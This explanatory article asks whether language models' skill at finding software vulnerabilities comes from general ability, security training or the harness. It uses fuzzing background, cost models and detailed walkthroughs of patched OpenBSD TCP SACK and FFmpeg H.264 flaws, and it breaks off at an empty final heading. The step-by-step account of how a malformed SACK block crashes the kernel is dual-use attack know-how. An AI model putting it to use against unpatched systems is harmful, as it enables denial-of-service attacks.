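# Where language models' ability to find software vulnerabilities comes from: general skill, security training or the harness

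## Fuzzing, crash detection and the three candidate explanations

Vulnerability discovery is the search for security flaws in software. People do it by reading code and by running programs on unusual inputs, and machines have done much of this testing for years. Since 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, have also found flaws, some of which had survived years of testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model made by Anthropic had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg.

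The source of language models' ability to find software vulnerabilities is an open question. It may be a by-product of general skill at code and reasoning, or it may come from deliberate training on security material. Or much of it may come from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, splits up the work, runs the model repeatedly and checks its output.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and memory errors

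A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do something it should not. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate tasks, and a model can be good at only one. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found hundreds of vulnerabilities. But when Anthropic's researchers had it try to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues.

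A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Zero-days are useful for judging models because there is no published report that a model could have memorised.

Most of the flaws that Anthropic has described are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. For example, a C program might reserve an array for three numbers and then store four. C does not check the array's bounds, so the fourth number is written to whatever memory comes next. *CWE-787*, the entry for this mistake in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the same example and lists the possible results: corrupted data, a crash, or the execution of code that the program should never run. Real cases are harder to spot because the count usually comes from the input. If a file states how many items it holds and the program uses that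 number without checking it, whoever made the file can partly control where the program writes.

### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing means running a program on very many machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided: they record which parts of the code each input reaches and use that record to choose what to try next. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with a widely used compiler, describes a loop of this kind:

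1. Take an input from the corpus, the stored collection of inputs, and mutate it by changing, adding or deleting a few bytes.
2. Run the program on the result.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.
4. If the program crashed, save the input that caused it. Otherwise start again.

A toy program in the same documentation crashes only when its input begins with "HI!". Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible combinations, so blind guessing would take a long time. The fuzzer instead finds the characters one at a time. An input that happens to start with H reaches the line that checks for I, so the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. In LLVM's sample log, the fuzzer reaches new code at the 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs and triggers the crash some time later.

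Coverage feedback can't guide a fuzzer toward a flaw that depends on an unusual combination of values if getting closer to that combination doesn't run any new code. The fuzzer may run every line of a function millions of times and never reach the one state in which the function fails.

A fuzzer also only produces bytes, so somebody has to write a small program that feeds them into the code under test. This program is the fuzz driver, which LLVM and Google call a fuzz target. Fuzzing engineers sometimes call it a harness too, but it is unrelated to the harness around a language model. Code that no driver calls stays untested however long the fuzzer runs. A driver must be fast and tolerate empty, huge and malformed inputs. LLVM advises keeping each driver narrow, for instance by writing a separate one for each file format.

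A memory error can go unnoticed. In the array example, the fourth number may overwrite something unimportant, and the program carries on. A crash oracle is a tool that automatically reports whether an input caused a memory error, and the standard one is AddressSanitizer. The compiler adds checks to the program, which then typically runs at about half speed. At the first bad memory access, the program stops and reports where it happened. AddressSanitizer catches writes past the end of an array, uses of memory that the program has already released, and several related mistakes. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, the tool should not produce false positives (reports of errors that are not real).

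That property matters a great deal for language models, which can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. A harness with a crash oracle can discard such reports without human review. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues noted that all 112 Firefox bugs Anthropic sent to Mozilla from Opus 4.6 were real. But this kind of oracle covers only memory errors. AddressSanitizer does not detect a login page that accepts the wrong password, because the page does not crash. A crash also does not establish how serious a flaw is.

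Google's OSS-Fuzz project combines these pieces into a free service for open-source software. It began in 2016, and by May 2017 it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg alone, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) update. The project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, gives a total of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. So when a model finds an old flaw in a project that OSS-Fuzz covers, the flaw has usually gone undetected through a great deal of automated testing, though that testing may not have run the flawed code. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) estimates that the service reached only around 30% of an average project's code in 2023.

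### Three ways to use a model

Models can help a conventional fuzzer by writing its fuzz drivers or its starting inputs. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) uses a language model to help build a collection of starting inputs. Many projects give their fuzzer a single sample file or none, because collecting good ones takes time. The fuzzer still finds the bug, and the model does ordinary programming work that volunteers rarely get round to.

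A model can also direct the search and run a fuzzer as one tool among several. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which model agents mark suspicious points in the code and a coverage-guided fuzzer helps test them. The system detected 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark. It also found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them.

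In the remaining approach, the model works without a fuzzer. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and builds a test to check it. Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview typically worked this way. The harness started an agent in an isolated container with the project's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed at a bug, ran the program to check, and repeated this as needed, ending with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Such an agent tries only a few inputs, each chosen to test a hypothesis, instead of the vast numbers that a fuzzer tries without interpreting them.

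The term "AI-driven fuzzing" suits driver writing and fuzzer-assisted search, but people sometimes apply it to hypothesis testing too, where it fits badly. The best-known finds of 2026, including those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, came mostly from hypothesis testing. Even specialists use the word "fuzzing" loosely. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) presents a system whose "seeds" are past bugs and whose agents look for similar ones by reasoning about code, a procedure that has almost nothing in common with the loop above. The system found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Several were complex logic errors that are hard for conventional fuzzers to reach.

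### From fuzz drivers to reading code, 2023 to 2026

Google's OSS-Fuzz team started by having a model write drivers. In its 2023 experiment, a tool picked out code that existing drivers barely covered, the model wrote a new driver for it, and the framework sent any compilation errors back to the model for another try. Coverage of one small library, tinyxml2, rose from 38% to 69% of its lines. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the method had added coverage in 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. Another was in a cJSON library function that already had a human-written driver, which shows that code can still contain bugs after a fuzzer has covered it.

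These results show that models could write working test code, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could read a function and identify what was wrong with it.

Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand, of Google's security research team Project Zero, took up that question in June 2024. Their harness, Naptime, gave a model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to report success, which the harness checked automatically. It also launched many independent runs, because a single run rarely explored more than one idea well. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested it on two parts of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of small artificial programs. The overflow test requires an input that uses a memory error to produce a forbidden result, so it is closer to building an exploit. The crash test requires only an input that triggers an error, which is closer to discovery. The table gives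 the scores with 20 attempts per problem. The crash test scores are from a corrected version, from which the researchers had removed an easy unintended solution.

| Model | Overflow test, plain prompt | Overflow test, Naptime | Crash test, plain prompt | Crash test, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
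| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The model is the same within each row, so the gains come from how the researchers used it, but not all of them come from tools. The plain prompt severely handicapped the model by demanding a bare answer with no written reasoning. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on the overflow test. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on that test, and Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such a harness at all. Every test program contained a bug, so the benchmark did not test the hard part of real searches, deciding where to look.

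Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, which found a real flaw in the database engine SQLite in autumn 2024. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The flaw resembles the array example, except that the program wrote before the start of an array instead of past its end. A field that normally holds a column number could also hold -1, which had a special meaning. One function didn't allow for this, so it calculated a negative position and wrote there. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

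The harness supplied the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a recent change to SQLite's code and instructions to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed. The agent's first test failed because it needed a missing extension, so the agent rewrote the test around another feature, and the program crashed. Its theory until then had been vague, and the bug it hit was slightly different from the one it was looking for. It explained the bug accurately only after the crash, so the crash detector helped it reach the answer as well as check it.

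Fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz's driver left out the extension that contained the faulty function, and another driver used an older version without the fault. But the team also ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the same program for 150 CPU-hours, with the relevant keywords already in its corpus, and it found nothing. The team acknowledged that AFL copes poorly with text formats such as database queries, and thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

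Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was on another scale. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues said that they had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects, some of which fuzzers had been testing for years. They described three in detail, all since patched:

- **GhostScript**, which processes PostScript and PDF files. The model tried fuzzing, then ordinary code review, and got nowhere with either. It then read the project's commit history, the log of past changes, and found an earlier security fix. Looking for other places that called the same function, it found one where the problem remained.
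- **OpenSC**, a tool for smart cards. Fuzzing and review failed here too. The model then searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found a series of operations that joined pieces of text without making sure that the result would fit. Existing fuzzers seldom reached that line, because so many conditions had to hold first.
- **CGIF**, a library for GIF images. The code assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. The model worked out from the compression algorithm, LZW, that this can fail: when the algorithm's table of patterns fills up, it inserts an extra reset code, and the output can end up larger than the input. Even tests that covered every line and branch could miss this.

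In two of the three cases, the model tried fuzzing first and it failed. In one of those, the model then found the vulnerability through the commit history. It found the CGIF vulnerability by reasoning about the algorithm itself, but the report does not say that it had tried fuzzing there. Readers can inspect the fixes because a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed to what appear to be the relevant code changes in all three projects.

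Carlini, Lucas and colleagues stressed that they used no custom harness and gave no special instructions. That is a fair description of a simple set-up, but the model still had a harness, which included a virtual machine, debuggers, fuzzers and a crash oracle. Afterwards Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates, and human researchers checked the results.

### What each explanation predicts

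In remarks reprinted by Willison (2026), Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, argued that language models are unusually well suited to this kind of work: "Pattern-driven. Huge corpus of operational public patterns. Closed loops." His reasons support more than one explanation, because the model has to learn the patterns from its training data, while the closed loops, in which a test quickly shows whether an idea was right, depend on the harness.

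Under the general-skill explanation, models find vulnerabilities because they have become good at reading code, reasoning about it and working for long stretches without help, all skills that developers trained for other purposes. Anthropic takes this position. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for its security abilities and that these emerged from broader improvements. General training data contains plenty of text about security, and general skill here includes what models learn from it.

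According to the security-training explanation, the ability comes mainly from training that deliberately included security tasks or traces from them. A trace is a recorded sequence of steps on a task, such as the reading, testing and crashing in a successful search. Finding a zero-day does not rule this explanation out, because a model that did not remember that particular flaw may still have practised on hundreds like it.

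The harness explanation is that success depends mainly on the system that picks targets, supplies tools, repeats runs and filters the output, and that many reasonably capable models would do well inside a good one. The security company AISLE has built such a system, which handles everything from scanning to checking the patch, though people choose the targets. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) credits it with all 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release. The result is impressive, but it can't show how much the system added without a run of the same model outside it.

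The explanations come apart when one ingredient changes and the others stay fixed:

| Explanation | A generally stronger model, same security training and harness | No security tasks in training, same general skill and harness | A better harness, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Many more finds | Little loss | Some gain, shrinking as models improve |
| Security-specific training | Little gain | Large loss, above all on unfamiliar types of flaw | Some gain |
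| Harness | Little gain once the model can use the tools | Little loss | Large gain, with weaker models close to stronger ones |

Few real comparisons are this clean, because a new model usually differs from the old one in both general skill and training data, and developers rarely publish what the data contained. The factors also influence each other. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that human researchers could work inside Naptime to record successful searches for training a model, in which case the harness would contribute to later security training.

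## Two old bugs that fuzzers missed, in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Claude Mythos Preview found both the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs while running in the same harness, so these two cases alone cannot show whether the ability comes from general skill, security training or the harness. They do show in detail how a search by hypothesis works. The maintainers have patched both flaws, and the fixes are public.

### One agent per file

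Each agent worked in its isolated container by the cycle of reading, guessing and testing already described. Around that cycle, Carlini and colleagues arranged three further steps:

1. Before the search, the model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that parses raw data from the internet, or handles logins, might get a 5.
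2. The harness starts agents on the highest-rated files and works down the list, giving each agent a different file to focus on. Each agent is a separate copy of the model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
3. A final agent receives each bug report, which comes with an input that triggers the bug, and a request to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting".

Without the split by file, parallel copies would find the same bug hundreds of times. The final agent filters out bugs that are technically valid but matter to almost nobody. Human contractors then check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

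This set-up gives the model no information about how network protocols or video formats go wrong. The harness includes steps for ranking the files and reviewing the reports, but the model does the ranking and reviewing. When an agent starts on the right file, it is therefore hard to say whether the harness or the model is responsible.

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, according to a dashboard published by Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. That rate covers several models, and Anthropic puts critical and high-severity findings first, so it may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates that the firms had not reviewed. The firms agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, but of 302 findings that the model rated critical, they rated only 170 critical. Anthropic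 says this is because the firms take account of each project's own severity rules, which the model does not have.

### How OpenBSD keeps track of missing data

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers every byte that a computer sends. The receiver replies with an acknowledgement, which in the original design covers only an unbroken run of bytes from the beginning. If bytes 1 to 9 and 15 to 20 arrive but 10 to 14 go missing, the receiver can confirm only bytes 1 to 9. The sender may then resend everything from byte 10 onward, including bytes 15 to 20, which the receiver already has.

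Selective acknowledgement (SACK), proposed in 1996 and added to OpenBSD in 1998, fixes this by letting the receiver report that it also has bytes 15 to 20. Each reported range is called a SACK block and has a start and an end.

The sender keeps a list of the gaps. In the example the list has one entry, the gap from 10 to 14, and the highest acknowledged byte is 20. When another block arrives, OpenBSD's code does two things in order:

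- It goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any gap that the block covers. A block for bytes 10 to 14 would delete the only gap.
- If the block starts beyond the highest acknowledged byte, the code adds a new gap at the end of the list. A block for bytes 26 to 30 would add a gap from 21 to 25.

The code adds a gap by writing a link into the last gap already on the list. A comment beside that line, visible in the patch from OpenBSD (2026), marks the pointer to the last gap as "not NULL", meaning that it points to something. The comment is wrong when a single block deletes the only gap and then adds a new one, because there is no last gap left. The code then writes through an empty pointer, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashes.

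In ordinary arithmetic this cannot happen, because a block must start at 10 or below to delete the gap in the example and above 20 to add a new one.

The code also failed to check that a block started at or after the oldest unacknowledged byte, although it did check that the block did not end beyond the data sent so far. Confirming bytes −5 to 9 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 9, but the missing check becomes dangerous because of how the code compares two byte numbers.

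### A number both below 10 and above 20

TCP numbers bytes with 32-bit values that return to 0 after 4,294,967,295. An ordinary "less than" would give the wrong answer when one number came from just before the wrap and the other from just after it, so OpenBSD subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the result.

In an 8-bit version of this method, byte numbers run from 0 to 255. A signed 8-bit result runs from −128 to 127, so the code adds or subtracts 256 to bring any difference outside that range back into it. To compare 3 with 250, the code calculates 3 − 250 = −247, which becomes 9. The result is positive, so 3 counts as later than 250, which is right if the count has just wrapped from 255 to 0.

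This works as long as the two numbers are less than half the range apart, as genuine byte numbers in a connection always are. But the code did not check where a block started, so a malformed block could start anywhere. The table shows the results of the two comparisons for the gap that starts at 10, with 20 as the highest acknowledged byte.

| Start of block | Start − 10 (signed) | At or below 10? | 20 − start (signed) | Above 20? |
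|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | yes | 15 | no |
| 15 | 5 | no | 5 | no |
| 30 | 20 | no | −10 | yes |
| 140 | −126 | yes | −120 | yes |
| 200 | −66 | yes | 76 | no |

The numbers wrap around like those on a clock face with 256 positions. A number less than half-way round ahead of another counts as later, and one further ahead counts as earlier. The number 140 is 130 steps ahead of 10, which is more than half-way, so it counts as earlier than 10. It is only 120 steps ahead of 20, so it counts as later than 20. Of the 256 possible values, the 11 from 138 to 148 count as both earlier than 10 and later than 20. The last of these, 148, is exactly half-way round from 20 and counts as later only because of the order in which the code subtracts.

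In general, the number of such values is the distance in bytes from the start of the gap to the highest acknowledged byte, plus one. For a distance of 10 bytes, that is 11 of the 2^32 possible 32-bit values, or about 1 in 390 million. For 64 kilobytes, it is about 1 in 65,500. The code's other checks on a block can only lower these shares.

OpenBSD released its fix on 25 March 2026, with two changes that would each have prevented the crash. The code now ignores any block that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte. In the example that byte is 10, so the code rejects everything that counts as below 10, including 138 to 148. It also adds a new gap only if the list still has a last gap to attach it to.

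Carlini and colleagues called this the most critical flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000. It let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP. In its errata, OpenBSD classifies the patch as a "reliability fix". In *OpenBSD 7.9*, a release review for the German news site Heise, Plura judged that such a crash had probably never happened in practice but still found the bug impressive. These views are compatible, because repeated crashes are serious for a firewall, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the flaw lets anyone take control of the machine.

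It also offers little evidence about building exploits. An input that proves the flaw exists already crashes the machine, so finding the flaw is almost the same as exploiting it. A 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw is a better test of that skill. It was found with the same harness, and the model built a working exploit for it.

### Why the OpenBSD flaw lasted so long

An outside check supports the reported age of the flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the history of the code around the fix and found that most of it was 25 to 27 years old.

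Plura pointed out that a fuzzer would have had to produce a block starting about 2.1 billion bytes away from the real gap. That partly explains why fuzzers missed the bug, but fuzzers can still hit rare values. OSS-Fuzz was already running 10 trillion inputs a day in 2017, and at that rate even a 1 in 390 million event happens often. Fuzzers also don't guess evenly across the whole range. They often flip single bits, and flipping the top bit of a 32-bit number changes it by exactly half the range, or about 2.1 billion.

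Two other obstacles probably mattered more. First, the faulty step runs only when a connection is open, the other side has not yet acknowledged some of the data, and the list holds exactly one gap when the block arrives. Isolated random packets never create that situation, so somebody would have to write a fuzz driver that does. Second, coverage feedback gives little help, because normal traffic already runs the lines that delete a gap and the lines that add one. An input that comes closer to doing both at once therefore reaches no new code.

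This is an inference from how fuzzers work. Carlini and colleagues do not mention any fuzzing of this function in their account of the OpenBSD flaw, so fuzzers may have missed the flaw partly because nobody ran a suitable one on that code.

People had examined the code before. OpenBSD's developers corrected other wraparound mistakes in the same function in 2005. Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), two researchers at the security company Check Point, studied the code after Netflix had found SACK flaws in Linux and FreeBSD. In *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, they reported that an attacker could make the list of gaps grow to as many as 32,000 entries. Each new gap requires a walk through the list to find its place, so the total work grows with the square of the number of gaps and can overload the processor. OpenBSD responded by limiting the list to 128 gaps. The researchers studied how long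 the list could get and reported nothing about what happens when it becomes empty.

### FFmpeg and slice number 65,535

Fuzzers certainly ran the buggy code in FFmpeg. The flaw is in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and groups these into one or more slices.

The decoder smooths the visible edges between macroblocks. This sometimes requires pixels from a neighbouring macroblock, but only if the neighbour belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each macroblock belongs to. To check a neighbour, the decoder looks up its entry and compares it with the number of the current slice.

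Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and had no upper limit. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with a marker that means "no slice here yet". The code writes this marker as −1, which sets all 16 bits to 1 and is 65,535 when read as an unsigned number. A real slice could therefore have the same number as the marker for an empty position.

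Each row of the table ends with a spare entry that no macroblock fills, so it stays at 65,535. In a frame three macroblocks wide, for example, each row has three entries for real macroblocks and then the spare. For the first macroblock of the second row, the entry just before it in memory is the first row's spare, which stands for a position off the left edge of the picture. While decoding slice 7, FFmpeg compares 7 with 65,535, finds no match and ignores the missing neighbour. In slice 65,535 the numbers match, so the decoder treats the missing neighbour as real and writes a few bytes just before the start of a block of memory.

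Ordinary video never comes near that count. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,160 macroblocks and a 4K frame has 32,400, so even a separate slice for every macroblock would fall short, and encoders use far fewer slices than that. In the FFmpeg commit *h264*, Giovara (2014) raised the constant MAX_SLICES to 32 because video from certain Cisco phones needed it. FFmpeg's developers had also written a warning for streams with too many slices, which advises users to increase the constant and recompile "if there are artifacts". They evidently knew that a stream could exceed the expected number, but the warning mentions only the effect on picture quality.

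The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg added its H.264 decoder. According to Carlini and colleagues, it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code. The "16-year-old" label counts from then. The fix, listed under Nicholas Carlini's name in FFmpeg's *Commit graph* (2026), makes the decoder reject any slice number of 65,535 or above.

Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement does not name the tools or the period, but the figure is easy to believe because the comparison is part of routine decoding. The line is harmless unless the slice number is 65,535, and a fuzzer has no good way to work towards that number. A frame with 301 slices runs the same code as one with 300, so a coverage-guided fuzzer has little reason to keep the larger file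 and build on it. A file that triggers the flaw would also be hundreds of kilobytes, even at a few bytes per slice, and fuzzers work best on small inputs that run quickly.

Fuzzing was still finding bugs in FFmpeg. The same log lists ten other fixes between 6 and 15 March 2026 for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, such as a negative block size and an overflow in a playing-time calculation. One bad value in a file is enough to trigger several of these bugs, whereas the H.264 flaw needs tens of thousands of slices in one frame, each unremarkable on its own.

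Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic did not regard the flaw as critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes outside a block of memory, and they believed it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The discovery is impressive because so much testing had missed the flaw, not because the flaw is severe.

### From sampling inputs to testing assumptions

Both flaws break an invariant, a condition that the code assumes always holds. The OpenBSD code assumed that the list still had a last gap when it added a new one, and the FFmpeg code assumed that no real slice had the number 65,535. The CGIF flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 found has the same form, since that library assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original.

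A fuzzer has no representation of an invariant, so it can break one only by chance. A reader who has spotted the invariant can work backwards from it to an input that breaks it. For FFmpeg, one line of arithmetic gives the slice number that looks the same as the empty marker in 16 bits. For OpenBSD, according to Carlini and colleagues, the model first noticed the missing check on the start of a block and then found the path to the empty pointer. Wraparound connects the two. A single well-chosen test can then show whether the bug is real, where random sampling might need hundreds of millions of tests.

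People search this way too, and it is hard work. In 2007 the Linux developer Ilpo Järvinen went through Linux's SACK code looking for block values that could break it. *Discard fuzzy SACK blocks* (Järvinen, 2007) lists the cases he considered, including blocks outside the valid range, blocks with start and end reversed, and "2^31 wrap problems". He admitted that he had some trouble following all the negations in one calculation. He checked it with a small brute-force search, which found nothing, and asked a colleague to review the reasoning. His patch made Linux discard invalid blocks before any other code could use them, so that later changes would be safe as well. A model can repeat this case-by-case analysis on every file in a project, including files that a person would skip because they assumed somebody had already checked them.

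The harness still relies on sampling, but in effect it samples hypotheses, while a fuzzer samples inputs. It has to find the right assumption among the thousands behind a large program, and most suspicions turn out to be wrong. The thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Experiments that give a small model the faulty OpenBSD function leave out most of this search.

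### A mistake with a public history

A model cannot have memorised a report of a zero-day, but it may have seen a very similar flaw. A flaw similar to the OpenBSD one was already public. Dillon (2018), in the commit message *kernel*, described a crash in DragonFly BSD, a related operating system. A byte number could appear to be both below the start of a SACK block and above its end, because the subtraction overflowed the sign bit, and the kernel then followed a null pointer. Dillon reasoned that this could not happen in normal use, so a malformed packet, accidental or deliberate, must have caused the crash. The flaw is in a different function, but the chain of errors is almost the same as the one Mythos Preview found more than seven years later.

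No one outside Anthropic can tell whether that message was in the model's training data. If it was, that is consistent with both the general-skill and the security-training explanations. The model may have learned the pattern from general training data, which contains public text such as commit messages. It may also have practised on similar flaws in deliberate security training, although Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. Or the model may not have needed an earlier example, since wraparound is a standard programming topic and the rest follows from reading the function carefully.

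The harness could also explain these finds. It sent agents to the files most likely to contain bugs, gave them many attempts and let them run the program, and both flaws are detectable because they crash it. In FFmpeg's case, AddressSanitizer could confirm the bad write automatically. Carlini and colleagues did not report results on these two projects for the same model without the file ranking or the repeated runs, or for a weaker model with them.

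The researchers chose these two cases as particularly interesting examples from the small share of findings that maintainers had already patched. The cases therefore show that such finds are possible, but not how often they occur. The published accounts explain each flaw but don't include the agent's step-by-step record, which might have shown whether the model recalled an earlier bug or worked the problem out from the code.

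## What a search costs

How often a model finds flaws like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg depends partly on how many runs someone pays for. If a mediocre model would find the same flaws given enough attempts, much of the credit belongs to the harness that organises the attempts and to whoever pays for them. Testing this requires knowing the price of a run and its chance of success.

### About $20 a run

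The roughly 1,000 runs that produced OpenBSD's SACK flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total, an average of at most about $20 per run. Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg and found further bugs in its H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders, among others.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, took "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. That covers only the model and the harness, not the time people spent checking the results. The findings also varied in severity.

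The one run that found the SACK flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Anyone repeating the search would have to pay for the failed runs too. Pesoli and colleagues make a similar point about tests in which a model finds a known bug again. When the tester points the model at the right part of the code, most of the search is already done.

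### Expected cost and the chance of success

Suppose that each run costs c and finds a particular bug with probability p, independently of earlier runs. Let E be the expected cost of finding the bug. The first run costs c, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the expected remaining cost is again E. Therefore E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p.

The chance that N runs all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of finding the bug at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses illustrative values of $20 for c and 1 in 1,000 for p.

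| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 0.1% |
| 693 | $13,860 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | $92,000 | 99% |

The expected cost is $20,000, but a buyer who spends that much has a 37% chance of not finding the bug. A 95% chance of finding it requires spending $60,000.

One success in 1,000 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 for p, the chance that a single run finds the SACK flaw. At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding the flaw again could be from $3,600 to $790,000. The true chance may well be below 1 in 1,000, because Carlini and colleagues chose to write about this flaw after finding it, and the same runs may have missed other OpenBSD flaws that are just as hard to find.

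The runs also had different chances of finding the bug, because the harness had agents focus on different files. Suppose, again for illustration, that five of the 1,000 runs started on the file with the SACK code and one of them succeeded. A run on that file would then have about a 1 in 5 chance of success, and repeating the find there would cost about $100. The other $19,900 would have been spent on runs that started elsewhere, because no one knew in advance which file contained the bug.

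### When a cheaper model is the better buy

People also have to check what the model reports. If each run produces r false reports on average and each costs h dollars to check, the expected cost per real bug rises to (c + rh)/p, plus a final h for checking the real one. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that checking a report takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, so h is between $50 and $500. The next table sets h to $200, leaves out the final check, and compares a model that costs $20 a run with one that costs $0.20. All the values are illustrative.

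| Model | Cost per run | Chance of success per run | False reports | Running cost per bug | Checking cost per bug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | $20 | 1 in 1,000 | none | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Stronger | $20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 runs | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Cheaper | $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | none | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Cheaper | $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100 runs | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
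| Cheaper | $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 runs | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |
| Cheaper | $0.20 | 1 in 200,000 | none | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

If a crash oracle removes every false report, the cheaper model is the better buy as long as its chance of success is more than a hundredth of the stronger model's. AddressSanitizer served as this oracle when Carlini and colleagues searched FFmpeg, and they had encountered no false positives. Without an oracle, the cheaper model's advantage can disappear. At one false report per ten runs, checking costs $20 per run, as much as running the stronger model, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that cost.

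The cheaper model is also the worse choice if it can't find the bug at all, because when p is zero, the chance of success stays zero however many runs there are. A weak model may have a decent chance of finding some bugs and no chance of finding others, so its average over many bugs is a poor guide to whether it would find a particular one.

Some general evidence from outside security work suggests how far extra runs can replace a stronger model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing at run time to reach the same score. Extra computing at run time helps smaller models more on easy tasks and larger models more on hard, long ones. Finding old flaws in heavily tested software is presumably one of the hard tasks.

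A harness can also combine the two kinds of model. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system in which cheap models propose and rank possible flaws, and stronger ones then try to confirm them. The system found 19 zero-days for about $300 in total, or $16 each. Skipping code also saves money. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports spending $1,461 on eight projects after a filter removed functions that did not need analysis. Analysing every function would have cost about $23,700. Neither cost is directly comparable with that of the OpenBSD search, because the targets were different and some code has far more bugs left to find.

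### Fuzzers, frontier models and open-weight models

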